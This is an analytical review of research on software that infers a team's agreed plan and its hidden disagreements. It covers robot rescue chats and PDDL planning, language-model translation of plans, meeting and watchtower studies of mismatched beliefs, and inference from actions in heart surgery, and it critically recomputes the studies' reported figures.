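The program doesn't work on raw text. Analysts first tagged each message by hand, listing the actions it mentioned and the order it put them in. These are the messages that Kim and colleagues print as examples, shortened, with gaps in the conversation after the fourth and the fifth:

| Message | What the tag records | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red robot takes rooms A–D, blue robot E–H | Eight inspections at the same time | One robot can't be in four rooms at once |
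| 2. First red to B and blue to G? | Two inspections together | The tag doesn't show that this is a question |
| 3. Red does B, C, D, A and blue does G, F, E, H | Four steps, two inspections in each | The order for red is a slip |
| 4. Oops, red does B, D, C, A | Four steps | The tag doesn't show that this is a correction |
| 5. Medics can go to B while the robot inspects C | Two actions together | Which medics, and which robot? |
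| 6. First, red inspects B | One action | "First" disappears, because the tag has nothing to put second |
| 7. Yes, and then red inspects D and the red medics go to B | Two actions together | "Then" refers to message 6, and the tag drops the link |

Each message covers only part of the plan and gives only a relative order. Message 2 puts two inspections side by side, but its tag alone doesn't show whether they come at the start or the end. The tags also leave out whether a message proposed, accepted or rejected something, so an idea the partner rejected counts as much as one she accepted.

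Teams also drop many of their ideas. In the 2013 conversations, 19% of the actions mentioned never reached the final plan. In 2015 the figure was 36%, and an average session had 90 mentions of actions and a final plan of 12 actions.

An ordinary planning program would fail if it treated every message as a rule, because messages 3 and 4 contradict each other. A purely statistical method would have too little data, since it would have to choose among a trillion plans using only a few dozen short messages. Kim and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches.

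### Scoring a candidate plan

To infer the team's plan from their messages, the program takes a candidate plan and calculates how likely the team would have been to write those messages if that had been their plan. It then multiplies this likelihood by a prior, which is how plausible the plan was before anyone wrote anything.

The prior depends only on whether the plan is valid, meaning that it reaches all the goals and breaks none of the rules in the PDDL files:

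p(plan) ∝ e^α if the plan is valid, and 1 if it is not

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The researchers set α to 10, which makes a valid plan e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as an invalid one at the start. They kept invalid plans possible because teams sometimes agree on them.

The rest of the score treats each message as a noisy sample of the plan. In this model, a speaker picks a few actions from the plan, and busy steps come up more often. If two of a plan's six actions happen in step 1, the chance of picking that step is 2/6. With probability 0.8 (called w_p in the paper), the speaker then names an action that really belongs to the chosen step. Otherwise the speaker names any action at random, which allows for mistakes and for ideas the team later dropped. Finally, the order in the message is compared with the order in the plan:

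p(order in the message | plan) ∝ e^β if the two orders match, and 1 if they do not

With β set to 5, a match multiplies the score by about 148.

Suppose there are two possible plans for room B, a valid one in which the robot enters before the medics and an invalid one in which the medics enter first. The table shows what happens as more messages put the medics first, if everything else in the score is equal.

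| Messages that put the medics first | Score of the valid plan | Score of the invalid plan | Favoured plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22,026 | 1 | Valid, by 22,026 to 1 |
| 1 | 22,026 | 148 | Valid, by 148 to 1 |
| 2 | 22,026 | 22,026 | Neither |
| 3 | 22,026 | 3,269,017 | Invalid, by 148 to 1 |

Two contrary messages cancel the advantage of validity, because 5 + 5 = 10. In the complete model, each contrary message has a little less effect, because the sender may have named the wrong action by mistake. If the plan contains only these two actions, that possibility reduces the factor of 148 to about 49, so the valid plan would still be more probable after two contrary messages but not after three.

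Checking validity can't decide between messages 3 and 4, because the red robot may inspect C and D in either order and both versions of the plan are valid. Each version matches one message and contradicts the other, and the remaining messages in the table don't favor either version. A human reader knows that "oops" cancels message 3, but the program doesn't receive that word.

It also ignores the order of the messages, so it can't simply prefer the later one. Kim and colleagues justify this by saying their data showed no clear relation between when a team made a suggestion and whether it was kept. Some teams returned to an idea from the start of the conversation. That is a fair reason not to trust late suggestions in general, but it doesn't justify ignoring order when a message explicitly corrects an earlier one. Kim and colleagues suggest giving each message its own weight, which could solve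 this problem, though short conversations may contain too little data to learn the weights.

### Searching a trillion plans

The program can't score every plan, so it searches by making small changes. It moves an action to another step, adds one or removes one, then compares the new plan's score with the old one's. It always keeps a better plan, and it keeps a worse one with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the old, so a plan with a tenth of the score is kept one time in ten. Keeping some worse plans lets the search move on from a plan that no small change would improve. Over many rounds, the search should spend most of its time on the most probable plans.

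Each change may make a valid plan invalid, so the program uses VAL, an existing validator, to check the finished plan against the PDDL files. Checking a plan is usually much faster than finding one, which matters because the 2013 version tried 1.2 million changes for each conversation.

For the 2015 version, the researchers looked at searches that had nearly succeeded and found that an action was often one step too early or too late. They then made the program try neighbouring steps more often. Accuracy rose in all three data sets, even though this version tried only 60,000 changes per conversation.

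### Measuring the agreement between two plans

Kim and colleagues scored the program on three measures and averaged them:

- Actions recovered: the share of the actions in the team's plan that the program also has.
- Discarded ideas rejected: the share of actions the team discussed but dropped that the program leaves out.
- Pairs in the right order: among the actions it recovered, the share of pairs that have the same order as in the team's plan.

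Suppose the team agreed on four actions in this order: robot to B, robot to D, medics to B, medics to D. They also discussed sending the mechanic to C and the blue robot to F, but dropped both ideas. The program's plan is robot to D, robot to B, medics to B, mechanic to C. It includes three of the four agreed actions (75%) and leaves out one of the two discarded ideas (50%). The three agreed actions it includes form three pairs, of which two are in the right order (67%). The average of the three scores is 64%.

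The papers describe the first measure as the share of *inferred* actions that appear in the team's plan. By that wording, it would have to be 100% whenever the program had rejected every discarded idea, yet one set of results has 61% on this measure and 100% of discarded ideas rejected. The figures make sense only if the measure is calculated as described earlier.

Counting pairs is a sensible way to compare orders because an extra action at the start of the program's plan doesn't change the order of the later actions. Comparing step numbers would mark all of those actions as wrong, since each moves by one step.

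The average is less convincing because it weights a missing inspection and a leftover idea equally. None of the measures gives the share of conversations in which the program got the whole plan right, and an operator would need to know that share before skipping the check.

### What the validator added

The 2013 study used 23 pairs of people, recruited around Boston and through an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The researchers also tested the program with damaged PDDL files and with no validator, and they reported their results as percentages.

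| 2013 study | Actions recovered | Discarded ideas rejected | Pairs in the right order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete files | 92.2 | 71.0 | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| One patient and one robot missing | 91.4 | 67.9 | 84.1 | 81.1 |
| Rule "inspect before people enter" missing | 90.8 | 68.5 | 84.2 | 81.1 |
| No validator | 88.8 | 68.2 | 73.4 | 76.8 |

The validator raised the average by 6.2 points, and two-thirds of that gain came from more accurate ordering of the actions. This makes sense because the rule that a robot goes in first determines the order of many pairs of actions that nobody spells out in a chat. The program lost little accuracy when the researchers deleted that rule. But the validator would then also accept a plan that sends medics into an uninspected room, so the small loss doesn't show that leaving out such a rule is safe.

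In 2015 the researchers used 48 pairs and three sets of conversations. Two sets came from the leak scenario, one from before the news that the red robot had broken down and one from after it. In the third, police and firefighters had to deal with two fires, a street robbery and three places where the police expected crime. Tasks had different durations, and some could happen only while others were under way. The table gives medians as percentages, first with the validator and then without it.

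| 2015 study | Mentions dropped | Actions recovered | Discarded ideas rejected | Pairs in the right order | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak, before the news (13 pairs) | 38 | 61 / 70 | 100 / 58 | 97 / 66 | 86 / 65 |
| Leak, after the news (21 pairs) | 17 | 77 / 100 | 100 / 54 | 83 / 81 | 87 / 78 |
| Police (14 pairs) | 53 | 97 / 81 | 89 / 95 | 97 / 81 | 86 / 82 |

The composite is about 86% in every row, but the scores behind it differ widely. In the leak scenario, the validator helped the program reject every discarded idea but made it recover fewer of the agreed actions. After the news, the program recovered 77% of them with the validator and 100% without it. Someone who cares most about not leaving out an inspection would prefer the version without the validator, even though its composite is lower.

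The police row probably contains an error. Kim and colleagues say the composite is the average of the three measures, but 97, 89 and 97 average 94, not 86. The figures for recovered actions and for order also match each other under every condition, including those with damaged files, so one column may be a copy of the other. If the composites are right, the figures it replaced would be about 72% with the validator and 70% without, so the validator may have helped very little in the conversations with the most dropped ideas.

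The validator helped under most settings, though. The researchers ran the program 613 times with different values for α, β and the other parameters, and it did better with the validator in 82% of the runs. They also had the program estimate from each conversation how often people named actions that they later dropped. This made it better at rejecting discarded ideas, but when it estimated all the settings at once, the composite fell by about 5%.

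Sometimes the program did best with an incomplete PDDL file. The researchers attribute this to some teams not finishing their plan and others misunderstanding a rule, such as the one that police must watch a crime spot for the full half hour. With a complete file, the prior pulls the answer towards a valid plan, which those teams had not agreed on. This is a drawback in a program meant to record the team's plan. It might be better to infer what the team decided and separately report any rule it breaks.

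The 86% is also probably too favourable. Each search in the 2015 study began only two to five changes away from the team's real plan, and in actual use nobody would have that plan to start from. The search could still move away from its starting point, since without the validator it ended at a composite of only 65% in the first set. The comparison between the two versions is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute figures. But the study doesn't show how often a search from a random plan would reach the right one.

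The participants needed no experience of emergency work, and Kim and colleagues note that experts may plan differently. Experts might leave more unsaid, which would give the program less information to infer the plan from. Using speech instead of typed chat would add recognition errors.

### A valid plan that nobody agreed on

At 83% accuracy, a robot's plan for a mission would contain several mistakes. In a plan of 12 actions, a program with the 2013 results would miss about one. The other 11 actions form 55 pairs, and the program would put about eight of those pairs in the wrong order. If the team had discussed and dropped three more actions, the robot's plan would still include about one of them.

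Many of these mistakes would do no harm, but the tie between messages 3 and 4 shows how one could. Suppose there is a patient in D, and the team means the corrected order, B, D, C, A, but the program infers B, C, D, A. The team expects the robot to finish D in step 2 and sends the medics in for step 3, when the robot is only starting to inspect it. The validator finds no error because the medics enter D in step 4 of the stored plan. It checks whether that plan works if everyone follows it, but the medics are following the team's plan.

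Kim and colleagues took precautions against this when they demonstrated the method with a PR2, a wheeled research robot. Two people planned a rescue by chat, an analyst tagged their messages, and the program inferred the plan. The two people then confirmed it before the robot received it. They were well placed to spot a mistake because they had just made the plan. During the mission, the robot also reported when it had inspected a room and found it safe. Even if the order is wrong, medics who wait for that report are protected and lose only time.

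The confirmation takes some of the effort that the program is meant to save. In 2013 Kim and colleagues named the speed and ease of correcting an inferred plan as their next topic, but the 2015 study doesn't measure either. Tagging takes even more effort. Typing in a plan of 12 actions would have been quicker than tagging 90 mentions, so the method can save work only if software does the tagging.

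### Language models as translators

Large language models are the obvious candidates for that job, and researchers have tested how well they turn ordinary language into PDDL. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) found that most models struggled to produce fully correct files. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites results in which over 96% of the files were grammatically correct but only 24.8% to 34.2% described the right task. Those results come from older models tested on Planetarium, a set of planning tasks with a reference file for each.

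*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automatic checks can catch such files. gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote each problem file from a task description and the PDDL domain file. The system accepted a file only if it was well formed, fitted the domain, had a solution and passed VAL, and if a second call to the model found that it matched the description. Otherwise the model got feedback and up to two more attempts.

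On Planetarium, with one worked example in the prompt, the system accepted 58.3% of the files, but only 41.7% of all files were equivalent to the reference. On tasks with durations and quantities, written in PDDL 2.1 like the rescue scenario, it accepted 73.3% of the files, but only 6.7% matched the reference. The second gap overstates the problem because a file can differ from the reference and still describe the task correctly. The Planetarium comparison is the better guide because it allows for different but equivalent goals. More than a quarter of the files accepted there were not equivalent to the reference.

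The researchers also checked 24 files by hand against the descriptions. The language model's verdict was right in 13 cases, hardly better than chance. It accepted 12 files, three of which misstated the task, and rejected 12, eight of which were correct. Rosa and colleagues report the same general pattern with the newer gpt-5.5 and opus-4.7, where acceptance was often high but agreement with the reference varied.

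Models do much better when they have to translate only the goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models from 2025 the domain and the list of objects, and asked them to translate 90 goals. Employees of the researchers' company, which uses planning software to test video games, wrote the goals in everyday language. The models translated 92% to 96% of them correctly. The scoring was also more generous than exact matching, because an expert accepted any correct version.

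Half of the 90 goals could not be expressed in the PDDL domain, and the correct response was to say so, but the models wrote a goal for two to four of those 45. This happened much more often with earlier versions of the prompt, before Balyo and colleagues added examples of why a goal might be impossible to express. Rescue teams often state goals that a planning domain cannot express, such as "keep somebody near the stairs in case it gets worse". If the model replaces such a goal with the nearest available one, the file looks complete but omits what the team wanted.

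Late changes are another weak point. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, added one sentence to standard planning problems, for example that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow one immediately afterwards. They tested models that wrote the plan directly and models that wrote a formal description for a solver. The extra sentence often halved the share of correct plans, and even Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model tested, dropped by around 30%. When the models could correct their code after error messages, they fixed many errors of form, but most of the remaining errors were errors of meaning, such as a missing condition. "Let's take B first" is a simpler change than many of the constraints in the study, but a team can make several such changes in one conversation.

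All of these tests used finished instructions from a single source, not a conversation in which two people propose ideas, reject them and correct themselves. Their error rates therefore don't show how well a model would do the analysts' job in Kim and colleagues' study. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (2025) surveys programs that listen to people's conversations and make suggestions or act in the background, without taking part.

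### Asking only about the doubtful parts

The closest current relative of the 2013 program keeps its statistics and uses a language model for the wording. Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, built software agents that share the work in a simulated kitchen while new orders arrive. Each agent keeps a probability for every way of dividing the tasks:

p(division of tasks | history) ∝ p(division) × p(actions seen | division) × p(messages | division)

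For the last term, the program uses the probabilities a language model assigns to the words of the message, given each possible division, so nobody has to tag anything.

When the agents couldn't see all of one another's work, those that exchanged messages finished 18 time steps sooner on average than those that didn't. Messages made little difference when the agents could see everything. The evidence is thin, with six runs for each setting and no human participants. The agents also used messages only to say who was doing what. They did not ask questions, negotiate or correct themselves, and those behaviors caused most of the difficulty in the rescue conversations.

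Their rule for when to speak could still be useful to a rescue team. An agent sends a message when its uncertainty, measured as entropy, exceeds a set fraction of the maximum. With two possibilities, entropy is at its maximum when they are equally likely, at 72% of the maximum when the odds are 80 to 20, and at 29% when they are 95 to 5. If the limit were half the maximum, the agent would send a message in the first two cases but not the third.

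Kim and colleagues' program could use the same rule, because it visits many plans and can count how often each order occurs. If C came before D in about half of them, it could prompt the team to say which room the red robot should inspect first, instead of having them confirm all 12 actions. This would save effort only where the program is uncertain about the orders it gets wrong. A language model that missed the "oops" and treated message 3 as final would assign high confidence to the wrong order and would not prompt the team.

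## Pairs on a watchtower: finding disagreement in what people say

The rescue program was built on the assumption that the people in each conversation had agreed on one plan. But if the medic expects the robot to start with room B and the operator still expects room A, there is no single plan for software to infer. Somebody first has to notice the disagreement, which is hard because neither person knows about it.

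### Meetings that seemed to end in agreement

*Automatic Prediction of Consistency among Team Members' Understanding of Group Decisions* (Kim and Shah, 2014) looked for this problem in recorded meetings. (Shah also worked on the rescue program, but this is a different Kim.) Teams of four played the staff of a company designing a remote control. After each meeting, every participant summarized the decisions in writing, and two annotators compared the summaries topic by topic. On 47 of 140 topics, at least one person's summary differed from the others, although the teams made all their decisions by consensus.

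Kim and Shah tried to predict which topics these were from the way people talked, ignoring the subject. They sorted remarks into four kinds:

- An option for the partners to decide on: somebody offers an idea while the team is still exchanging information, such as making a lost remote control beep.
- A proposal: somebody offers an idea after the team has exchanged the information it needs, for example by asking a colleague to look into a small transmitter.
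- A commitment: somebody backs an idea at that later stage, as the colleague does by answering "Okay. Sure."
- An unendorsed option: somebody mentions an idea without expecting anyone to act on it.

To separate the two stages, the researchers looked for the last remark in the discussion that gave information. This works on a recording, but during a meeting nobody knows whether a later remark will give more information.

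The program used two hidden Markov models. This kind of model represents a conversation as moving through a few stages that can't be observed directly. Training estimates which remarks are likely in each stage and which stage tends to come next. Kim and Shah trained one model on topics that everyone understood alike and the other on the rest. For a new discussion, the program calculated how likely each model was to produce that sequence of remarks and speakers, and chose the model with the higher likelihood. Another version also used head gestures, such as nods that showed understanding. The baseline used the same method with conventional labels, such as "assessment" and "comment about understanding".

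| Method | Accuracy | Disagreements caught | False alarms on topics without disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional labels | 51.4% | 36.5% | 41.1% |
| The four kinds of remark | 62.1% | 44.7% | 29.5% |
| The four kinds and head gestures | 64.2% | 55.3% | 31.1% |
| Always answering "no disagreement" | 66.4% | 0% | 0% |

I added the last row, which follows from the 93 topics without disagreement. It has the highest accuracy but is useless, so accuracy is a poor measure here. The best version would flag about 55 of the 140 topics, and 26 of those flags would be right. A flagged topic would therefore have a 47% chance of containing a disagreement, compared with 34% for all topics. The gain is real but small, and a quarter of the unflagged topics would still contain a disagreement.

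The improvement over the baseline was statistically significant, but the test compared versions of the program with one to five hidden stages, all on the same meetings. It shows that the improvement doesn't depend much on the number of stages, but provides little evidence about whether it would hold for other meetings.

Qin, Wang and Kim (2017) tested the method again in *Joint Modeling of Content and Discourse Relations in Dialogues*, using 129 discussions from the same collection. It got 60.5% right, against 66.7% for always answering "no disagreement". Their own program used other clues, such as whether several people responded positively after somebody explained an idea, and whether the others picked up the main speaker's words. It got 68.2% right, only two more discussions than always answering "no disagreement". On a score that gives equal weight to discussions with and without disagreement,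 however, it reached 63.1, against 50.5 for the older method and 40.0 for always answering "no disagreement".

### Telling the team what to review

Kim and Shah (2016), in *Improving Team's Consistency of Understanding in Meetings*, then put their predictor into a system that took part in planning meetings about an imaginary emergency. It suggested the topics that the team would gain most from reviewing together. In an experiment with 30 participants, objective measures of understanding were 17.5% higher with this system than with a baseline interactive system. According to Kim's 2015 thesis of the same title, these measured how consistently the team members understood the plan.

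The baseline was also interactive, so the gain probably didn't come just from adding software to the meeting. But the 30 participants formed at most 15 teams, and because the emergency was imaginary, the result doesn't show that the teams would have carried out their plans better.

Even such an inaccurate predictor could help, probably because a wrong suggestion does little harm in a meeting. Suppose the team discussed nine topics and its members disagree about three. If they review three topics at random, they will find one disagreement on average, compared with about 1.4 if they review three that the 2014 program flagged. An unnecessary review takes a minute or two, while a missed disagreement could send someone into the wrong room. False alarms would be much more harmful during an emergency, when nobody has a minute to spare.

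*MeetMap* (2025) describes a newer kind of feedback, a map of the discussion that a language model helps to make during an online meeting. Users rated it higher than shared notes for reaching consensus, whether they or the AI arranged the map, and didn't report a higher workload. However, these are users' own ratings, and the design teams in Kim and Shah's recordings had also reached consensus on topics they turned out to understand differently. Comparing separately written summaries would be a better test of shared understanding.

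### One player has the instructions, the other the binoculars

A remark such as "Okay. Sure." can show that someone has committed to something without showing what they think they have committed to. To find that out, software has to track what each person believes. In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) tried this with 20 pairs of people playing a video game.

Both players stand on the same watchtower and have to find and photograph certain objects. The Spotter has detailed written descriptions of the targets but can't see far. The Photographer has powerful binoculars but no descriptions. They talk over an audio channel, and the Photographer finds a target only if the Spotter describes it well enough. Each pair played four eight-minute levels, on law enforcement, mountain rescue, beach patrol and poaching. A little over five minutes into each level, fog or white noise made the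 task harder.

A language model helped transcribe the conversations, and people checked the result. A second model then went through the transcript and updated a record of each player's beliefs, goals and commitments after every remark. It marked four types of discrepancy, which apply equally well to the rescue plan with the robot and the medic:

| Type | Meaning | Example from a rescue plan |
|---|---|---|
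| Omission | A member lacks something that a teammate knows and that their own role requires | The leader has decided to start with B, but the medic hasn't heard |
| Contradiction | One member believes something and another believes the opposite | The medic believes the robot will start with B, and the operator believes it won't |
| False belief | A member believes something that known facts contradict | The medic believes the robot has finished B, but it is still in A |
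| Unsupported belief | Nothing available confirms or contradicts what a member believes | The leader believes the floor above B will hold for another hour |

The types overlap. If the operator knows that the robot is still in A, the medic's false belief also contradicts the operator's belief. One type can also lead to another, because a medic who hasn't heard about the change will keep believing the old order. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz think that frequent omissions probably produce more contradictions.

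### A discrepancy every 27 seconds

The model found 1,447 discrepancies in total, or about 18 per pair in each level. Most were omissions. False and unsupported beliefs were rare, usually no more than two in a level. Totals for individual pairs ranged from 44 to 176.

The discrepancies averaged one every 27 seconds over 640 minutes of play, and one every 11 seconds for the pair with the most. An assistant that reported each one would talk almost constantly. Most of them can't have been urgent. The Spotter begins each level knowing a page of details that the Photographer doesn't, so the game's design creates omissions, and the pair remove many of them by playing. A team whose members all start with the same information might have a very different mix of discrepancies, and Kowalyshyn and Scheutz warn that their results may not carry over to such teams.

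They also tested whether a pair's earlier discrepancies predict its later ones. For each pair, they predicted the number of discrepancies in the fourth level by averaging the counts from the first three. Across the 20 pairs, predicted and observed counts correlated at 0.56 (p = 0.01), so the predictions account for about 31% of the variation in the observed counts.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz point out that stable differences between teams could produce this correlation. Suppose one pair has about 30 discrepancies in every level and another has about 10. The average of the first three levels will predict the fourth well for both pairs, even if nothing in the earlier levels affected it. One pair may simply talk more, which gives the model more chances to find a discrepancy, and the researchers compared total counts, not counts per remark.

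The pair the paper examines most closely, Team 6, had many discrepancies in the first two levels, few in the third and many again in the fourth. The paper interprets the third level as a success the team couldn't sustain, but it could equally be one unusual level followed by a return to normal. A stricter test would check whether a level with more discrepancies than usual for that pair tended to be followed by another.

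Even if the correlation reflects only stable differences, it could help a trainer pick out pairs that need practice. This would work only if pairs with many discrepancies also perform worse, and the evidence that they do comes from two teams.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz scored Teams 8 and 16 on three targets, giving points only for things the players confirmed seeing. Team 8 got 8 points out of 19, and Team 16, which had more discrepancies, got 5. Neither team got any points for the hardest target, a poacher in a field with kangaroos. Team 8 was two points ahead on a helicopter landing pad and one point ahead on a water tower. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz say that these scores "strongly correlate" with the model's assessment. But with only two teams, the correlation is always perfect, whether positive or negative, and if discrepancies had nothing to do with performance, the team with more of them would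 still score lower half the time. Scoring the other 18 teams the same way would be much more informative.

The conversations are more convincing than the scores. Team 16's players were confused about whether they were looking at the same water tower. An assistant should catch this kind of disagreement, and a listener could have caught it from their words alone.

### Can a language model keep track of who believes what?

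The watchtower results depend on the model that marked the discrepancies. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz write that this model updates the players' beliefs as well as human annotators do, citing work under review, but their published test of other models gives reason for caution.

For that test, *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025) used recordings of another search task. A searcher walks through a building looking for coloured boxes while a director elsewhere guides them by voice, using a map with errors. Six of the recorded conversations, with 1,142 utterances in total, included video from the searcher's head camera. After each utterance, an annotator wrote down what each person believed, wanted and had committed to, and what each thought the other believed.

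Three language models did this from the transcript, as did two people who then settled their differences. Two people who could also watch the video produced the reference version. A language model acting as judge compared every other version with the reference and sorted the differences into the same four types. Here the types describe mainly the *annotator's* mistakes. An omission, for example, means that the annotator missed an update that the reference includes. These are the totals for the six conversations:

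| Annotator without video | Contradictions | Omissions | Unsupported beliefs | False beliefs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 958 | 383 | 233 | 3 | 1,577 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 181 | 394 | 645 | 18 | 1,238 |
| Gemma (Google) | 813 | 1 | 446 | 5 | 1,265 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 25 | 3,396 |

Two of the models probably appear to have done better than the people only because of how the work was judged. Each model judged its own work, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged the people's. The researchers checked the judges' findings by hand for the first conversation only. They confirmed 155 of 177 mistakes for o3-mini, 147 of 186 for Gemma, 383 of 528 for Claude and only 98 of 187 for the people, who therefore had the fewest confirmed mistakes in that conversation. The researchers checked only the mistakes that the judges reported, so we don't know how many the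 judges missed.

The models' most distinctive fault was adding beliefs and goals that the reference didn't support. Claude did this 1,510 times and the people 233 times. In the watchtower method, an invented belief for one player can look like a disagreement with the other. If the medic says "okay" and the model records that she thinks A is finished, it will report a disagreement that doesn't exist.

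Kowalyshyn and Scheutz found that the models' errors clustered around remarks about where things are and around broken speech. In one case, the searcher answered "yes", and Gemma added a belief about the searcher's knowledge of a platform and a cubicle that the reference didn't contain. In another, the director said "and uh there's a cubicle on your right hand side", and o3-mini invented a new goal for the director. They suggest that the "uh" triggered this error, which is possible, but one example isn't enough to establish it. Running the model again without the "uh" would be a simple test. Claude correctly recorded no change after "okay so um".

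All three models are several generations old, so the exact error rates are probably out of date. Newer models may well handle hesitations and directions better, and the researchers suggest that a map of the building might help with the spatial errors.

A language model could also look for signs that people are checking or correcting their understanding, instead of reconstructing their beliefs. To predict team performance, Riverside Research (2025) had one label such remarks in YouTube videos of *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, a game in which one player can see a bomb and the others have the instructions for defusing it. This is easier for the model, since "wait, which wire?" shows doubt no matter what the speaker believes. But it finds only the misunderstandings that somebody has begun to suspect. The videos also may not be typical, because people choose which games to upload.

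### What to do about each type

A single similarity score shows only that two people understand the plan differently. The four types are more useful because they need different repairs.

When someone has left out a fact, somebody has to pass it on. If the same kind of fact keeps going missing, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz recommend a fixed routine for communicating it. On the watchtower, the Spotter could read out the whole description before the search begins. The assistant should pass on only the facts that the listener needs for their next action, because otherwise it will interrupt every 27 seconds.

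The leader should resolve a contradiction, and both people involved should hear the question and the answer. Telling the operator that the medic expects B first doesn't settle who is right, and if each privately switches to the other's view, they will still disagree. Until the leader decides, the software should mark the order of the rooms as unsettled, because updating the stored plan would make one side's version look like a decision.

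Discussion doesn't help with a false belief that everyone shares. Somebody has to check the belief against the world, and here the software may have better information than the team. If the robot reports its position, the software can warn the medic that the robot is still in A. But the software can't use its stored plan to determine what the *team* decided, because that plan may be out of date. If it did, it would treat everyone who had heard the leader's change as mistaken.

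An unsupported belief may be true, so correcting it would be premature. The team can look for evidence, or keep the belief as an assumption and prepare in case it is wrong. If the leader thinks the floor above B will hold for an hour, someone can inspect it, or the medic can keep an exit clear.

Their 2025 paper ranks contradictions as the most serious type and omissions as the least, on the grounds that a missing fact misleads people less than a wrong one. The 2026 paper ranks them by situation, with contradictions worst when people must act together at once, false beliefs worst during an action, and omissions worst when the consequences are irreversible. The later view is more convincing because an omission alone can put someone in danger. For example, a medic who never hears that the robot has changed rooms may walk into an uninspected one.

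### Changes that nobody mentions

As Kowalyshyn and Scheutz note in their 2025 paper, better language models can reduce errors from misreading a conversation, but they can't recover information it doesn't contain. Some updates in the reference version came from things the searcher saw or did that neither person mentioned, so no annotator could have inferred them from the transcript.

The same would happen in the earlier example where the casualty walks out of B and nobody mentions the change of plan. If the people say the same things as in a rescue where he stays inside and the team keeps to its plan, the two transcripts are identical. A program that reads only the transcript then has to give the same answer for both, and it will be wrong about one of them, however capable the model is. At best it can guess from how often plans change at that stage.

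Silence also causes the opposite error. A Photographer who has already spotted the water tower may not bother to say so, and the model may then wrongly record an omission.

A team can make silence more informative by agreeing on calls that everybody must make. If anyone leaving a room has to say so, and the medic walks out of B without a call, her position and the missing call together show that something is wrong. To detect this, the software needs data on her position from outside the conversation, such as the movement data that researchers have used to study surgical teams. Without that data, a missing call could mean that she is still in B or that she left and forgot to call.

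## Operating-room teams: inferring disagreement from what people do

A transcript records only what a team says, but people's actions can also show what they believe. If a colleague asks a nurse for sutures and she walks past the cabinet that holds them, she has probably misunderstood. Seo, Kennedy-Metz and colleagues wrote a program to detect such misunderstandings in heart surgery (*Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, 2021). The program is a first step towards an "AI coach" that would watch the team and warn it before a mistake harms the patient.

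### A drug that has to go in slowly

While a patient is on a heart-lung machine, the drug heparin keeps the blood from clotting. Afterwards the surgeon asks for protamine, which reverses the heparin, and begins to remove the machine's tubes. A resident (a trainee anaesthetist) has to give the protamine in small amounts over 5 to 10 minutes, because giving the whole dose at once, called a bolus, can cause a life-threatening reaction. Anaesthetists always give heparin as a bolus, so an inexperienced resident may expect to give protamine the same way.

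Seo and colleagues cite a real case in which a resident did so despite a senior anaesthetist's supervision. Zenati, Leissner and colleagues treat the case as a near miss in *First Reported Use of Team Cognitive Workload for Root Cause Analysis* (2018) and associate it with a distraction that had overloaded the anaesthetist.

Listening to the team may not reveal this misunderstanding. A request for protamine is consistent with either way of giving it, and neither person has a reason to say more. A sterile drape also separates them, so the surgeon may not see what the resident is doing.

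Even when people speak, software may not transcribe them accurately. In *Actionable Real-Time Modeling of Surgical Team Dynamics via Time-Expanded Interaction Graphs*, De Luca, Longa and colleagues (2026) used recordings from a single room microphone of simulated knee operations. Noise and the team's switching between German and English often made automatic transcription unreliable, so two people corrected the transcripts by hand.

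In the 2021 study's second task, a scrub nurse, who stays in the sterile area, asks a circulating nurse for either sutures from a cabinet in the room or a scalpel from the storage area next door. The program can detect that the scrub nurse has asked for something, but not what she asked for.

### From actions to beliefs

The program needs a model of the task, which lists the possible situations and what each action changes. For protamine, a situation is defined by whether the protamine phase has begun, how much of the dose the patient has received, how many tubes the surgeon has removed and how the patient is doing. In the model, a bolus brings the dose to 100% in one step and causes an adverse reaction with a probability of 0.8. Small doses cause an allergic reaction with a probability of 0.01.

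It also needs a model of how each person would act under each possible understanding of the plan. A resident who expects to give small doses, for example, rarely gives a bolus. From there the calculation works like the rescue program's, with actions in place of messages. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each understanding by the probability of each action under it:

p(understanding | actions) ∝ p(understanding) × p(action 1 | understanding, situation) × p(action 2 | understanding, situation) × …

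The program does this for each person separately and picks the most probable understanding. If the two people's results differ, it reports a misalignment.

The following calculation for the two nurses uses invented probabilities. The program detects the scrub nurse picking up a needle holder, which she would use for stitching. It then detects the circulating nurse turning towards the far side of the room and walking past the suture cabinet.

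| | Sutures | Scalpel |
|---|---|---|
| **What the scrub nurse wants:** starting probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Picks up a needle holder | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Result | 86% | 14% |
| **What the circulating nurse thinks she wants:** starting probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Turns towards the far side | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Walks past the cabinet | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Result | 7% | 93% |

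The program reports a misalignment because the scrub nurse most probably wants sutures and the circulating nurse is most probably fetching a scalpel. The probability that their goals differ is 0.86 × 0.93 + 0.14 × 0.07, or about 81%. Before the circulating nurse passed the cabinet, this probability was 60%.

The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. The formula treats the two nurses' understandings as independent, so with these numbers they have a 50% chance of disagreeing before anybody acts. But one nurse has just told the other what she wants, and people usually understand such requests. If the two nurses agree 95% of the time, the same three actions give only an 18% probability of a misunderstanding. Most probably, then, both mean the scalpel, and the scrub nurse picked up the needle holder for some other reason.

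### How well the program did in simulation

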